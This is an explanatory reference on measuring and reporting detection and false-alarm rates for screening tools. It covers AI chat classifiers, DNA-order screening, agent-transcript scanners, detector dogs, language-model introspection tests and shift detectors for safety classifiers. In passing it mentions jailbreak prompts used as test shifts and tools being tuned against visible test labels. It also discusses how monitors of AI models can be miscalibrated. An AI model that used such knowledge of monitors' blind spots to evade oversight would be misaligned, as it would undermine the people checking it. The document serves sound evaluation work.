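# Reporting detection sensitivity and false-alarm rates for AI screening tools

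## What a screening tool gets right and wrong

A screening tool flags items that may be hazardous and lets the rest through. The items may be chat messages, orders for synthetic DNA, logs of what an AI agent did, or whole AI models suspected of a hidden behaviour. A flagged item usually goes to a slower, more careful check, such as review by a moderator or a phone call to the customer. An unflagged item usually gets no further check, so people who use the tool rely mainly on unflagged items being safe. How far they can do so depends on how often the tool misses hazards, but that rate means little unless they also know how often it flags harmless items.

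### Three tools

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screens part of its chat traffic for conversations about building nuclear weapons. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year probing Claude for nuclear risks, then gave the company a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels each conversation "concerning" or "benign". Telling the two apart is hard because a student's nuclear engineering coursework can look a lot like a conversation about building a weapon.

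Companies that make DNA to order have a similar sorting problem. They screen orders for "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code that could contribute to disease or toxicity. Current tools compare an order with controlled and unregulated sequences to see which it resembles more, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026). Human experts settle the ambiguous matches. In the workflow that *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* sets out, a flagged order is not automatically refused but prompts a further check on who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

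Evaluators of AI agents have begun to screen transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did. Evaluation runs can use between 100 million and a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, far more than people can review by hand. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners, which are language models that read a transcript using a written prompt that describes what to look for. The scanners look for flaws that would spoil a test result: the agent could access the answer, a tool it needed was broken, guessing was enough to pass, or the instructions left the answer format unclear. A transcript in which a software package failed to load is not hazardous in the usual sense, but a scanner's right and wrong results are counted the same way.

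Counting a screening tool's errors requires a yes-or-no decision on whether each item is hazardous and whether the tool flagged it. Both decisions take judgment. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. (A company engaged by the vendor paid for the study; the vendor could correct factual errors but had no editorial control.) Tuzhykov counted a victim's message as hazardous if the harm was still going on and as harmless if it was over, because only ongoing harm calls for intervention. A message that the service recorded without asking anyone to act counted as let through. In the transcript study, human reviewers graded each flaw from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear flaw that changes the pass rate), so someone has to choose the grade at which a flaw counts as a hazard, and a different choice gives the same tool different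 error rates.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Every item the tool screens has one of four outcomes. If the item is hazardous, flagging it is a hit and passing it is a miss. If it is harmless, flagging it is a false alarm and passing it is a correct pass. The names come from signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and which psychologists use to study how well people detect faint sights and sounds, though Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* calls a correct pass a "correct reject".

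Suppose a developer tests a tool on 200 items known to be hazardous (catch trials) and 2,000 known to be harmless (blank trials). The tool flags 190 of the hazardous items and 20 of the harmless ones. The developer then puts it to work on 100,000 items, of which 100 are hazardous. If the tool goes on making errors at the same rates, the counts come out like this:

| Outcome | Item | Tool's response | Count in the test | Count in use |
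|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | hazardous | flags it | 190 | 95 |
| Miss | hazardous | lets it through | 10 | 5 |
| False alarm | harmless | flags it | 20 | 999 |
| Correct pass | harmless | lets it through | 1,980 | 98,901 |
| Total | | | 2,200 | 100,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts. Several fields arrived at them separately and use different names for them. Landy matches the hit rate in psychology with sensitivity in medicine, and false alarms and misses with Type I and Type II errors in statistics. In Google's machine-learning course, "recall" and "probability of detection" mean the same thing.

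| Rate | What it is a share of | Other names | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | hazardous items that the tool flags | hit rate, recall, true-positive rate, detection rate, probability of detection | 95% | 95% |
| Miss rate | hazardous items that the tool lets through | false-negative rate, Type II error rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | harmless items that the tool flags | false-positive rate, probability of false alarm, Type I error rate, one minus specificity | 1% | 1% |
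| Precision | flagged items that are hazardous | positive predictive value | 90.5% | 8.7% |
| Prevalence | all items that are hazardous | base rate | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Sensitivity and the miss rate involve only the hazardous items, and the false-alarm rate only the harmless ones. Precision mixes the two groups, so it depends on how many of each there are. In the test the developer chose that mix. In use the world does, and precision falls from nine flags in ten to fewer than one in eleven although the tool has not changed at all. (The five misses also end up in a different crowd, 98,906 items that the tool let through; their share of that crowd is the residual hazard rate.)

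With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for prevalence, the relation is:

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. In the example, perfect sensitivity would add five hits and raise precision from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 16%. Higher sensitivity will therefore do very little for a developer whose reviewers complain of useless flags.

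Tuzhykov's study shows the same drop in a real product. On English messages about social engineering, in which someone manipulates a person into giving up money or access, the service flagged 92.5% of harmful cases and 4.3% of harmless ones. About half of the test cases were harmful, and 95.7% of flags were correct. At a prevalence of 1%, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only about 18% of flags correct. That figure may be too low for ordinary traffic, because Tuzhykov had language models write the test cases and told them to make most of the harmless ones resemble harmful ones. It may be too high for a platform where people mostly talk about money or dating.

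A screening tool with low precision can still be useful. In the running example, reviewers who read 1,094 flagged items find 95 of the 100 hazards; without the tool, they would have to read nearly all 100,000 items to do as well. Whether about ten false alarms per hazard is tolerable depends on the consequences of each one. Landy points out that a false alarm in airport baggage screening leads to a closer search and an annoyed passenger. At a DNA company, a false alarm can take up an expert's time, and Baum and colleagues warn that as demand grows, false alarms may overwhelm the experts who review orders.

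The table also assumes that the 95% and 1% measured in the test will hold in use. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, predictive values change with prevalence while sensitivity and specificity are stable for practical purposes, though the make-up of the tested population can change even these. That qualification matters a lot for AI tools, because a sensitivity figure is always an average over a particular collection of hazards. Tuzhykov's service caught 95.1% of messages written by perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports by third parties about harm to someone else (sent without the special settings that the vendor offers for such reports). If half of a platform's hazardous messages came from perpetrators and half from third parties, the service's sensitivity there would be about 79%.

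### Why a detection rate alone is empty

A tool that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100% and its precision equals the prevalence, so reviewers still have to read every item. A program that flagged 95% of items at random would have the same 95% sensitivity as the tool in the example, but its false-alarm rate would be 95% instead of 1%.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* uses the example of a medical test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. The test detects nearly everyone who has the disease, but it also comes back positive for 84% of the people who don't, so a positive result is very weak evidence of disease.

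A false-alarm rate means little without a detection rate, since a tool that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero. Anthropic published both numbers for its nuclear classifier. In preliminary testing on several hundred synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms. The company took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion. On live traffic, though, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The synthetic test had given no sign of this problem. The harmless prompts in a test therefore need as much care as the hazardous ones, and a result of zero false alarms shows only that the tool did not flag those particular prompts.

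### Why accuracy misleads when hazards are rare

Accuracy is the share of all items, hazardous and harmless together, that a tool gets right. It is not a fair summary of both kinds of error. Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996) recounts the classic demonstration, which comes from weather forecasting. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

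The counts explain how. Tornadoes occurred on 51 occasions, and Finley had forecast 28 of them, a sensitivity of 55%. He also forecast 72 that never came. The 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado" swamped everything else. (There is a trap in the vocabulary here. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian reference page, gives a "false alarm ratio" of 72%, which is the share of Finley's alarms that were false, or one minus precision. His false-alarm rate, the share of tornado-free occasions on which he raised an alarm, was 2.6%.)

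The same thing happens in the running example. The tool classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 items correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%. A tool that flags nothing misses every hazard but classifies 99,900 items correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%. It scores higher because it makes only 100 errors, all misses, while the working tool makes 1,004, nearly all false alarms. Accuracy counts a missed hazard as no worse than a false alarm, which hardly anyone who screens for weapons would accept.

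Within months of Finley's paper, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed a better single number, which amounts to sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Finley scores 0.52 on it, and the tool in the example scores 0.94. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both score zero, as they should. But Peirce's number doesn't show how a tool's errors divide between misses and false alarms. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% gets the same score as one with 99% and 5%. In the example, the second tool would miss one hazard instead of five but raise 4,995 false alarms instead of 999. Some users would gladly accept that and others wouldn't have the staff to check the extra alarms, so users need both rates to decide.

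Accuracy also depends on the mix of items in the test, which readers often cannot see. Anthropic reported that its classifier had an overall accuracy of 96.2%, caught 94.8% of concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Together, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. That share is far higher than in real traffic, where Anthropic says nuclear conversations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were concerning, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an accuracy above 99.99%, but the classifier would still miss one concerning conversation in nineteen.

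A reader also can't calculate the false-alarm rate from accuracy without knowing what share of the test sequences were hazardous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent blinded test sequences to the developers of several DNA screening tools, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* reports better than 95% sensitivity and 97% accuracy for every tool. A tool with exactly 95% sensitivity and 97% accuracy would have a false-alarm rate of 1% if half the test sequences were hazardous, but 2.8% if a tenth were. A company that fills 100,000 harmless orders would get 1,000 false alarms at the first rate and 2,800 at the second.

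## Blank trials and catch trials

To measure either rate, a tester needs items whose true status is known before the tool evaluates them. Experimental psychologists developed methods for using such items long before anyone screened DNA orders.

### Where the method comes from

Psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. According to *Dos and don'ts of psychophysical methods for interpretability of psychometric functions* (2019), early experiments by Gustav Fechner in 1860 and F. M. Urban in 1908 had people judge whether one weight was lighter than another, heavier or the same. The experimenters knew what both weights weighed, so they could tell when an answer was wrong. Detection is harder to check. If an experimenter plays a faint tone on every trial and asks whether the listener heard it, "yes" is never wrong, so a listener with poor hearing who says "yes" to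 please the experimenter will do as well as one with excellent hearing.

The remedy is to present no stimulus on some trials. In the yes-no experiment that Landy describes, each trial presents either a faint stimulus or nothing (a blank screen or silence), and the participant says whether anything was there. Someone who says "yes" to silence as often as to tones has given no evidence of hearing the tones.

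In signal detection theory, an honest observer can say "yes" to silence because the evidence that reaches the observer fluctuates even when nothing is there. On a foggy night, for example, an honest and attentive person will sometimes see a figure in an empty street. Experimenters therefore measure false alarms rather than only excluding the people who make them. They use the false-alarm rate and the hit rate together to estimate how well an observer can tell something from nothing (d′) and how readily the observer says "yes" (the alarm threshold). Landy traces the theory to two 1954 papers on signals in noisy communication channels, one by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox and one by Van Meter and Middleton, and to Green and Swets's 1966 textbook.

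### Two meanings of "catch trial"

Psychologists often call a trial with no stimulus a "catch trial". In security and quality control, the term usually means a trial with a planted target, such as a dummy weapon in a suitcase. Both kinds of trial are meant to catch people who give the easy answer without checking. The easy answer is "yes" in a hearing test and "no" at a checkpoint where nearly every bag is harmless.

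Here, as before, a catch trial always contains a hazard and a blank trial never does. The experiments below come from fields with their own vocabularies, which translate as follows:

| Field | Blank trial | Catch trial |
|---|---|---|
| Psychophysics | no-stimulus trial, often "catch trial" | signal trial |
| Detector dogs | blank area | area with a hide |
| Concept injection in language models | control trial, sham run | injection trial |
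| Monitoring for shifts in traffic | null stream, negative control | shifted stream |

### What each kind of trial can show

Blank trials, which contain no target, measure a tool's false-alarm rate, and catch trials, which do contain one, measure its sensitivity. Neither kind can measure the other rate, however many trials are run, so even ten thousand blank trials would leave the miss rate unknown.

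In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight language models whether someone had altered their internal computations, and included sham runs with no alteration, an idea Ferrara credits to psychophysics. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial. Such a model gets a perfect score on one kind of trial and zero on the other, so a tester who ran only one kind would misjudge its ability to detect alterations.

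A poor result on catch trials can come from a faulty test as well as from an incapable model. None of Ferrara's eight models could tell real alterations from shams. To check that a capable model could pass the test, Ferrara ran the same procedure on a model trained specifically for the task, and it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams correctly.

### Detector dogs and their handlers

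A drug or explosives detection dog works with a handler, who watches the dog and calls the alert. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* regarded detection as a team effort. One pointed out that a dog, unlike a gun, doesn't work the same for everyone who handles it. Testing the dog therefore also tests the handler, including what the handler expects to find.

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested how much handlers' expectations matter. They had 18 dog-handler teams search four church rooms that contained no drugs or explosives, so every search was a blank trial. According to Scientific American's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts*, one room was untouched, one had a sheet of red paper on display, one had hidden sausage snacks as a decoy, and one had red paper over the snacks. The researchers falsely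 told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents and that red paper sometimes marked their location.

Each team searched the four rooms twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers called 225 alerts, about 1.6 per search, and every one was false. The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, perhaps because the handlers expected to find something in all of them. But searches with no alerts were more common in rooms without red paper. In the rooms that had it, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper influenced the location of alerts more than the sausage did.

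That doesn't give an ordinary false-alarm rate for detector dogs, because nobody normally lies to the handlers. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, ran a milder test with 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams. Each team searched two areas that each held one hidden target, then a blank area. Half the handlers knew that there were two targets in the three areas; the others didn't know how many there were. In the blank area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, and knowing the number of targets made no significant difference. Two of eight sport handlers who knew that there were only two targets, and had already found both, still called an alert in the blank area.

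The professional teams found the target in 50% of searches of the first area and 65% of searches of the second. These rates show that the dogs often missed the target, but they don't measure how often the dogs alerted when no target was there. Results from the blank area suggest that the alerts also deserve a good deal of doubt.

### Rules for designing the trials

The order of blank and catch trials should be random. If they alternate, or if all the blanks come at the end, an item's position reveals what it is, and the effect of the item can't be separated from the effect of its position. In DeChant and colleagues' experiment, the blank area always came third. Professional dog teams gave false alerts in 15% of searches in each of the first two areas and 40% in the third. The difference was not statistically significant, but even if it had been, the experiment could not have shown whether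 the dogs were reacting to a blank area or to searching a third area in a row.

Nobody who can influence the result should know which trials are which. With dogs, that means the handler and any judge in the room. DeChant and colleagues compared searches in which the judge watched with searches in which the judge faced the wall, and found similar accuracy. Their judge was a researcher who knew about unintentional cues, so the result may not apply to a police trainer who wants the dog to pass. With software, a file name, a timestamp or a batch of items arriving at once from a new account may reveal which items are tests. A developer who can see the labels can adjust the tool until it passes, which is a reason to send developers unlabelled items, as NIST did with its DNA test set.

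The person who scores the responses also needs to be blinded, because responses are often ambiguous. In *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, two experimenters separately coded videos of the dogs working. They disagreed only on one false alert, which one of them had not recorded but which was plainly visible when they watched the video again. If a scorer knew which samples were positive, errors like this could all fall in the same direction.

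Blanks should resemble the hazards in everything but the hazard. Suppose a trainer hides drugs in small tins and leaves the blank rooms with no tins in them. A dog that has learned the smell of tins will then score perfectly. An AI tool can pick up on the same sort of accident: if the hazardous messages in a test are long and the harmless ones short, a tool that measures length will look like a good detector of hazards. Blanks that are too unlike the hazards also make the false-alarm rate look better than it is. Tuzhykov's lookalike harmless messages guard against that. (Whether the planted hazards resemble real ones is a separate question.)

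Testers should not tell operators what proportion of the test items are blanks. Landy works out that an ideal observer who knows this proportion, and for whom both errors are equally bad, should say "yes" when the evidence is more than a certain number of times as likely under "hazard" as under "no hazard". That number is the ratio of harmless to hazardous items, so it is 1 when half the items are hazardous and 999 when one in a thousand is. An operator who hears that half the test items are hazardous therefore has good reason to flag much weaker evidence than on an ordinary working day, and the test will overstate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to expect in use.

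People don't follow the formula closely. Sport handlers who knew the number of targets searched the blank area for 69 seconds less than those who didn't, but gave about as many false alerts. In *The influence of catch trials on response caution*, a higher proportion of catch trials consistently lengthened the part of people's reaction time not spent deciding, but its effects on how cautiously they decided were less clear. The effects are hard to predict, which seems to me a good reason not to disclose the proportion. A program that scores each item alone against a fixed threshold isn't affected by the proportion, but its human reviewers might be, and so might a language model whose prompt mentions it.

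Finally, a test needs enough of both kinds of trial. A tool that raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless items has about a one in five chance of raising none on 30 blanks. Testers tend to use few blanks because they don't expect to learn much from them.

### Asking a language model whether someone has tampered with it

A language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Researchers can find the pattern for a concept such as bread by recording the activations on a prompt about bread and subtracting the average for other words. In concept injection, they add this pattern to the activations while the model is running and ask the model whether it notices anything. The model's answer is the screening tool here, and the injected concept stands in for the hazard. The result matters to people who oversee AI systems because some of their methods rely on what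 models report about themselves.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on catch trials, which had an injected concept, and blanks, which had none. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of catch trials. Lindsey recorded no false alarms from any production model on 100 blanks. Some replies were hard to score. After an injection of "secrecy", for example, Opus 4.1 reported something that "might be an injected thought" and then said it wasn't certain. Lindsey had another model grade the replies against fixed criteria.

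A higher detection rate does not always mean better detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports results for the base version of Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base model claimed to detect an injected thought on roughly 40% of catch trials, twice Opus 4.1's rate of 20%, but it also claimed to detect one on 42.3% of blanks. The fully trained version detected fewer injections but raised no false alarms.

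The wording of the question can cause false alarms, as the red paper did with the dog handlers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the early part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed them, and then asked the model about them. With a plain question, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states changed these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. A poetic text about attention raised the probability of "yes" to 47% with nothing injected, and an injection lowered it. Without blank trials, many of those "yes" answers would have looked like detections.

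Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models. The table lists their result for one of them, Qwen3-235B, with the others.

| Experiment | "Yes" on catch trials | "Yes" on blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey), concept also named correctly | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked only if it is experiencing anything unusual (Lindsey) | 42% | 20% |
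| Gemma3-27B, base (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B, fully trained, weaker injection (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
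| Qwen3-235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |

Three rows show a "yes" rate of about 40% on catch trials, but they reflect different abilities to detect injections. The base version of Gemma can't detect them at all. Opus 4.1, when asked only whether it is experiencing anything unusual, answers "yes" about twice as often after an injection, but Lindsey judged that only 2 of the 50 replies suggested real awareness of one. Qwen2.5-Coder with the explanatory document almost never answers "yes" without an injection.

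The last row looks best, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 blanks on Qwen3-235B, compared with 61,575 catch trials. They also found a subtler problem. Uninjected trials lack both the concept and any disturbance to the model's computation, and the disturbance alone might make the model more inclined to say "yes". Lindsey had checked for this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no rise in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept and asked a question closer to the real one, whether *another* model had received an injection. For injections at many layers, the model said "yes" to this about as often as when asked about itself.

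At the layers where the two questions produced the same answers, the detection rate is not evidence that the model notices anything about itself, even though the ordinary blanks produced no false alarms. At the layers where the answers differed, the model still claimed 29% of the time, in one setting, to feel as though it had hands. It claimed an injection into itself more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is real there. I find that reasonable, though the case depends much more on the closely matched questions than on the absence of false alarms in the 30 blanks.

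These experiments also show why testers have to define the hazard before they can identify blank trials. Lindsey injected random patterns, which correspond to no concept, at high strength, and Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Those nine reports are hits if the hazard is any tampering with the activations, but false alarms if it is an inserted concept.

Ferrara's negative result should be reported alongside the positive ones. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, a randomly chosen altered run got a stronger "yes" than a randomly chosen sham run 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Ferrara used several kinds of alteration and models with at most 15 billion parameters, fewer than any model in the table whose size is public.

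### Paired null streams

Some tools monitor a stream of items rather than judging each one separately. A safety classifier, which scores each prompt for how harmful it looks, can become unreliable when users start to write differently. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a detector for such shifts. It compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than a set amount.

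Each catch trial was a stream of 500 harmless prompts that then shifted to 300 of a new kind, such as reworded harmful prompts or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Leong ran 800 catch trials across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, and paired each with a null stream of 500 harmless prompts and no shift. The detector raised an alarm on every shifted stream, but in 68 cases it did so before the shift, which leaves 732 detections (91.5%).

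Leong then counted a detection only if the detector raised no alarm on the paired null stream. The detector had raised an alarm on 45 null streams, but 7 of those pairs had already failed because of an early alarm, so the new requirement removed another 38 detections. That left 694 of 800, or 86.8%. The detector missed no shifts, and all 106 failures were false alarms, either early or on the null stream.

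The stricter figure of 86.8% is less misleading than 91.5% on its own, but it is hard to interpret. An alarm on a null stream doesn't prove that the alarm on its partner was a fluke, and a reader who sees only 86.8% would probably assume that the detector misses 13% of shifts. Reporting the detection rate (91.5%) alongside the false-alarm rate (45 of 800, or 5.6%) is clearer. Even the 5.6% may be too low, because Leong set the alarm threshold using null streams from the same pool of prompts as the controls, and one of those streams contained the same 500 prompts as every control. The harmless opening stretch of the shifted streams came from a different pool, and the detector raised false alarms there in 8.5% of cases.

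### A blank that may contain a hazard

A tester has to know that a blank contains no hazard. That is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when no tone was played and Lindsey knows which trials had no injection. It is much harder for a company testing its tool on real messages. Companies still have good reason to use real messages. Anthropic's tests on synthetic prompts had not revealed its nuclear classifier's false alarms, and Leong found that the shift detector's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on a mixture of harmless prompts from several sources, unless its threshold had been reset on similar traffic.

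Suppose, then, that a tester draws 10,000 messages from live traffic, assumes that they're all harmless, and counts every flag as a false alarm. If a share *c* of them is in fact hazardous, the measured rate will be

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − *c*)*f* + *cs*

where *f* is the true false-alarm rate and *s* the sensitivity. With ten hidden hazards, a tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a true false-alarm rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 1.09%, which hardly matters. A much more selective tool, with a true rate of 0.01%, will appear to have 0.105%, ten times too high, and nearly all of its supposed errors will be correct detections.

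An unread message from live traffic is therefore not a blank trial, however likely it is to be harmless. It becomes one when someone checks it by a method that doesn't depend on the tool. Using the tool itself to clean the sample makes things worse. To build the mixed traffic, Leong discarded every prompt that the safety classifier scored above 0.5. A filter like that throws out the harmless prompts that the classifier finds suspicious, which are the very ones that would count as its false alarms, and keeps any harmful prompts that it overlooks. (Leong was testing the shift detector rather than the classifier, but the detector works from the classifier's scores, so the filter removed the highest of those too.)

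If the tester only wants the false-alarm rate, reviewers can read just the flagged messages and remove any real hazards from the count. Hazards that the tool missed stay in the sample as supposed blanks, but at one in 20,000 messages they barely change the false-alarm rate. Because nobody has identified these misses, a sample checked this way can't be used to estimate the miss rate.

Catch trials need the same check, because a planted hazard can be lost. For one of the five shifts, Leong embedded harmful passages in long harmless texts. The test program cut every text off after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. The detector still raised the alarm, and for all four classifiers it did so faster, on average, than for reworded harmful prompts. The alarms correctly indicated that the traffic had changed, but they aren't evidence that the detector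 can find a harmful passage buried in a long text, since most of the texts no longer had one.

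## Sensitivity, the alarm threshold and the detection limit

Catch trials measure a tool's sensitivity and blank trials measure its false-alarm rate, but both rates change when someone moves the tool's alarm threshold. A developer can report a higher sensitivity by lowering the threshold, even if the tool is no better at recognising hazards. Signal detection theory uses separate measures for how well a tool distinguishes hazardous items from harmless ones (d′) and where its threshold sits (the criterion, *c*).

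### Two sets of scores and one threshold

Most screening tools give each item a score and flag the items that score above a threshold. Hazardous items score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores usually overlap. For example, a chemistry student's question may score higher than a carefully worded request for help with a weapon. When scores overlap, no threshold can sort every item correctly, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the tool miss more hazardous items.

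In the standard version of the theory, which Landy sets out, both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. If we scale the scores so that the harmless ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of the hazardous scores is d′. With the threshold at *t*, the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless scores above *t*, and the hit rate *H* is the share of hazardous scores above *t*.

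A tester knows the two rates and wants to work back to d′ and *t*. The function *z* turns a share into a position: *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.95) is 1.645 and *z*(0.01) is −2.326. If a share *F* of harmless items scores above the threshold, then *t* = −*z*(*F*). If a share *H* of hazardous items does, the threshold lies *z*(*H*) below their average, so d′ − *t* = *z*(*H*). Adding the two equations gives

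d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The criterion is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages, *t* − d′/2, which works out as

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means that the tool demands strong evidence before it flags anything, and a negative *c* means that it flags readily. (Landy measures *c* from the harmless average instead, so a report that quotes *c* has to state where zero is.)

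The tool in the running example flags 95% of hazardous items and 1% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 1.645 + 2.326, or 3.97, and its *c* is +0.34. A tool that flags 99% of hazardous items and 5% of harmless ones has the same d′, but its *c* is −0.34. Under the theory, these are the same tool at two different thresholds. The table adds two stricter thresholds and shows the results of all four for the running example's 100,000 items, 100 of which are hazardous.

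| False-alarm rate | *c* | Sensitivity | Hazards missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +1.73 | 60% | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.1% | +1.10 | 81% | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | +0.34 | 95% | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 5% | −0.34 | 99% | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches four more hazards but produces 3,996 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if one missed hazard is worse than 999 false alarms. Peirce's number, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, drops from 0.94 to 0.60 at the strictest setting, even though the tool's ability to distinguish hazards from harmless items is unchanged.

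Landy also derives the best place for the threshold when the two errors have different costs. In the notation used here,

best *c* = (1/d′) × ln[(harmless items per hazardous item) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

With 999 harmless items per hazard, the setting with 1% false alarms is best if a miss is about 258 times as bad as a false alarm, and the setting with 5% is best if a miss is about 3,900 times as bad. The best threshold is higher when hazards are rarer and lower when misses are more serious. Landy notes that airport baggage screeners face the same trade-off, and that people are poor at choosing a threshold when targets are very rare.

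"Sensitivity" has several meanings. This reference follows doctors in using it for the hit rate, while psychologists use it for d′. Lowering the alarm threshold raises the hit rate but doesn't change d′. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* gives an older psychological meaning, 1 divided by the strength of the weakest stimulus that an observer can detect. In chemistry, "analytical sensitivity" can mean how steeply an instrument's reading rises with concentration.

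### The curve behind the two rates

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The four rows of the table are points on one such curve. The curve starts where the tool flags nothing, ends where it flags everything, and bows upwards in between. If a tool can't tell the two kinds of item apart, its curve is a straight diagonal line.

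Real observers trace a bowed curve on the plot, which was evidence for the theory. According to the National Academies, psychologists until the 1950s mostly believed in a true sensory threshold, below which a stimulus has no effect. An observer with such a threshold who guesses more freely should instead move along a straight line towards the top right corner.

If a tool outputs scores, a tester can run the trials once and calculate both rates at every threshold afterwards. A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" gives one pair of rates. Asking it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 gives four pairs, because the tester can count answers of 2 or more as flags, then 3 or more, and so on.

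Developers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Ferrara's 50.07% for models asked about tampering was such an area. In the running example, the tool misses 40% of hazards at a false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand, even though the area is 0.9975.

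The area under the curve doesn't show this because it weights all false-alarm rates equally. Thresholds with false-alarm rates below 1% occupy one hundredth of the plot's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A tool that caught no hazards at false-alarm rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an area of 0.99. On a service that carries a million harmless messages a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms a day, so the owners may have no use for the part of the curve above that rate.

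Reporting the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative. The tester decides what false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle, sets the threshold so that this share of blanks scores above it, and then counts the catch trials that also score above it. Suppose the reviewers in the running example can read about 200 items in every 100,000. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 181 flags, which is within that limit, so the relevant sensitivity is 81%, not 95%. The tester should confirm the false-alarm rate on fresh blanks, because the rate measured on the blanks used to set the threshold tends to be slightly too low.

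### When a rate is 0% or 100%

The formula for d′ gives no finite value if a tool catches every hazard or raises no false alarms, because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), so zero false alarms on 100 blanks becomes 0.5 out of 101. Landy credits Hautus with the advice to apply the correction in every case, even when no rate is 0 or 1, because this biases the estimates less than correcting only the cases that have such a rate. In Landy's example, 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60 give a d′ of 1.17 before the correction and 1.15 after it.

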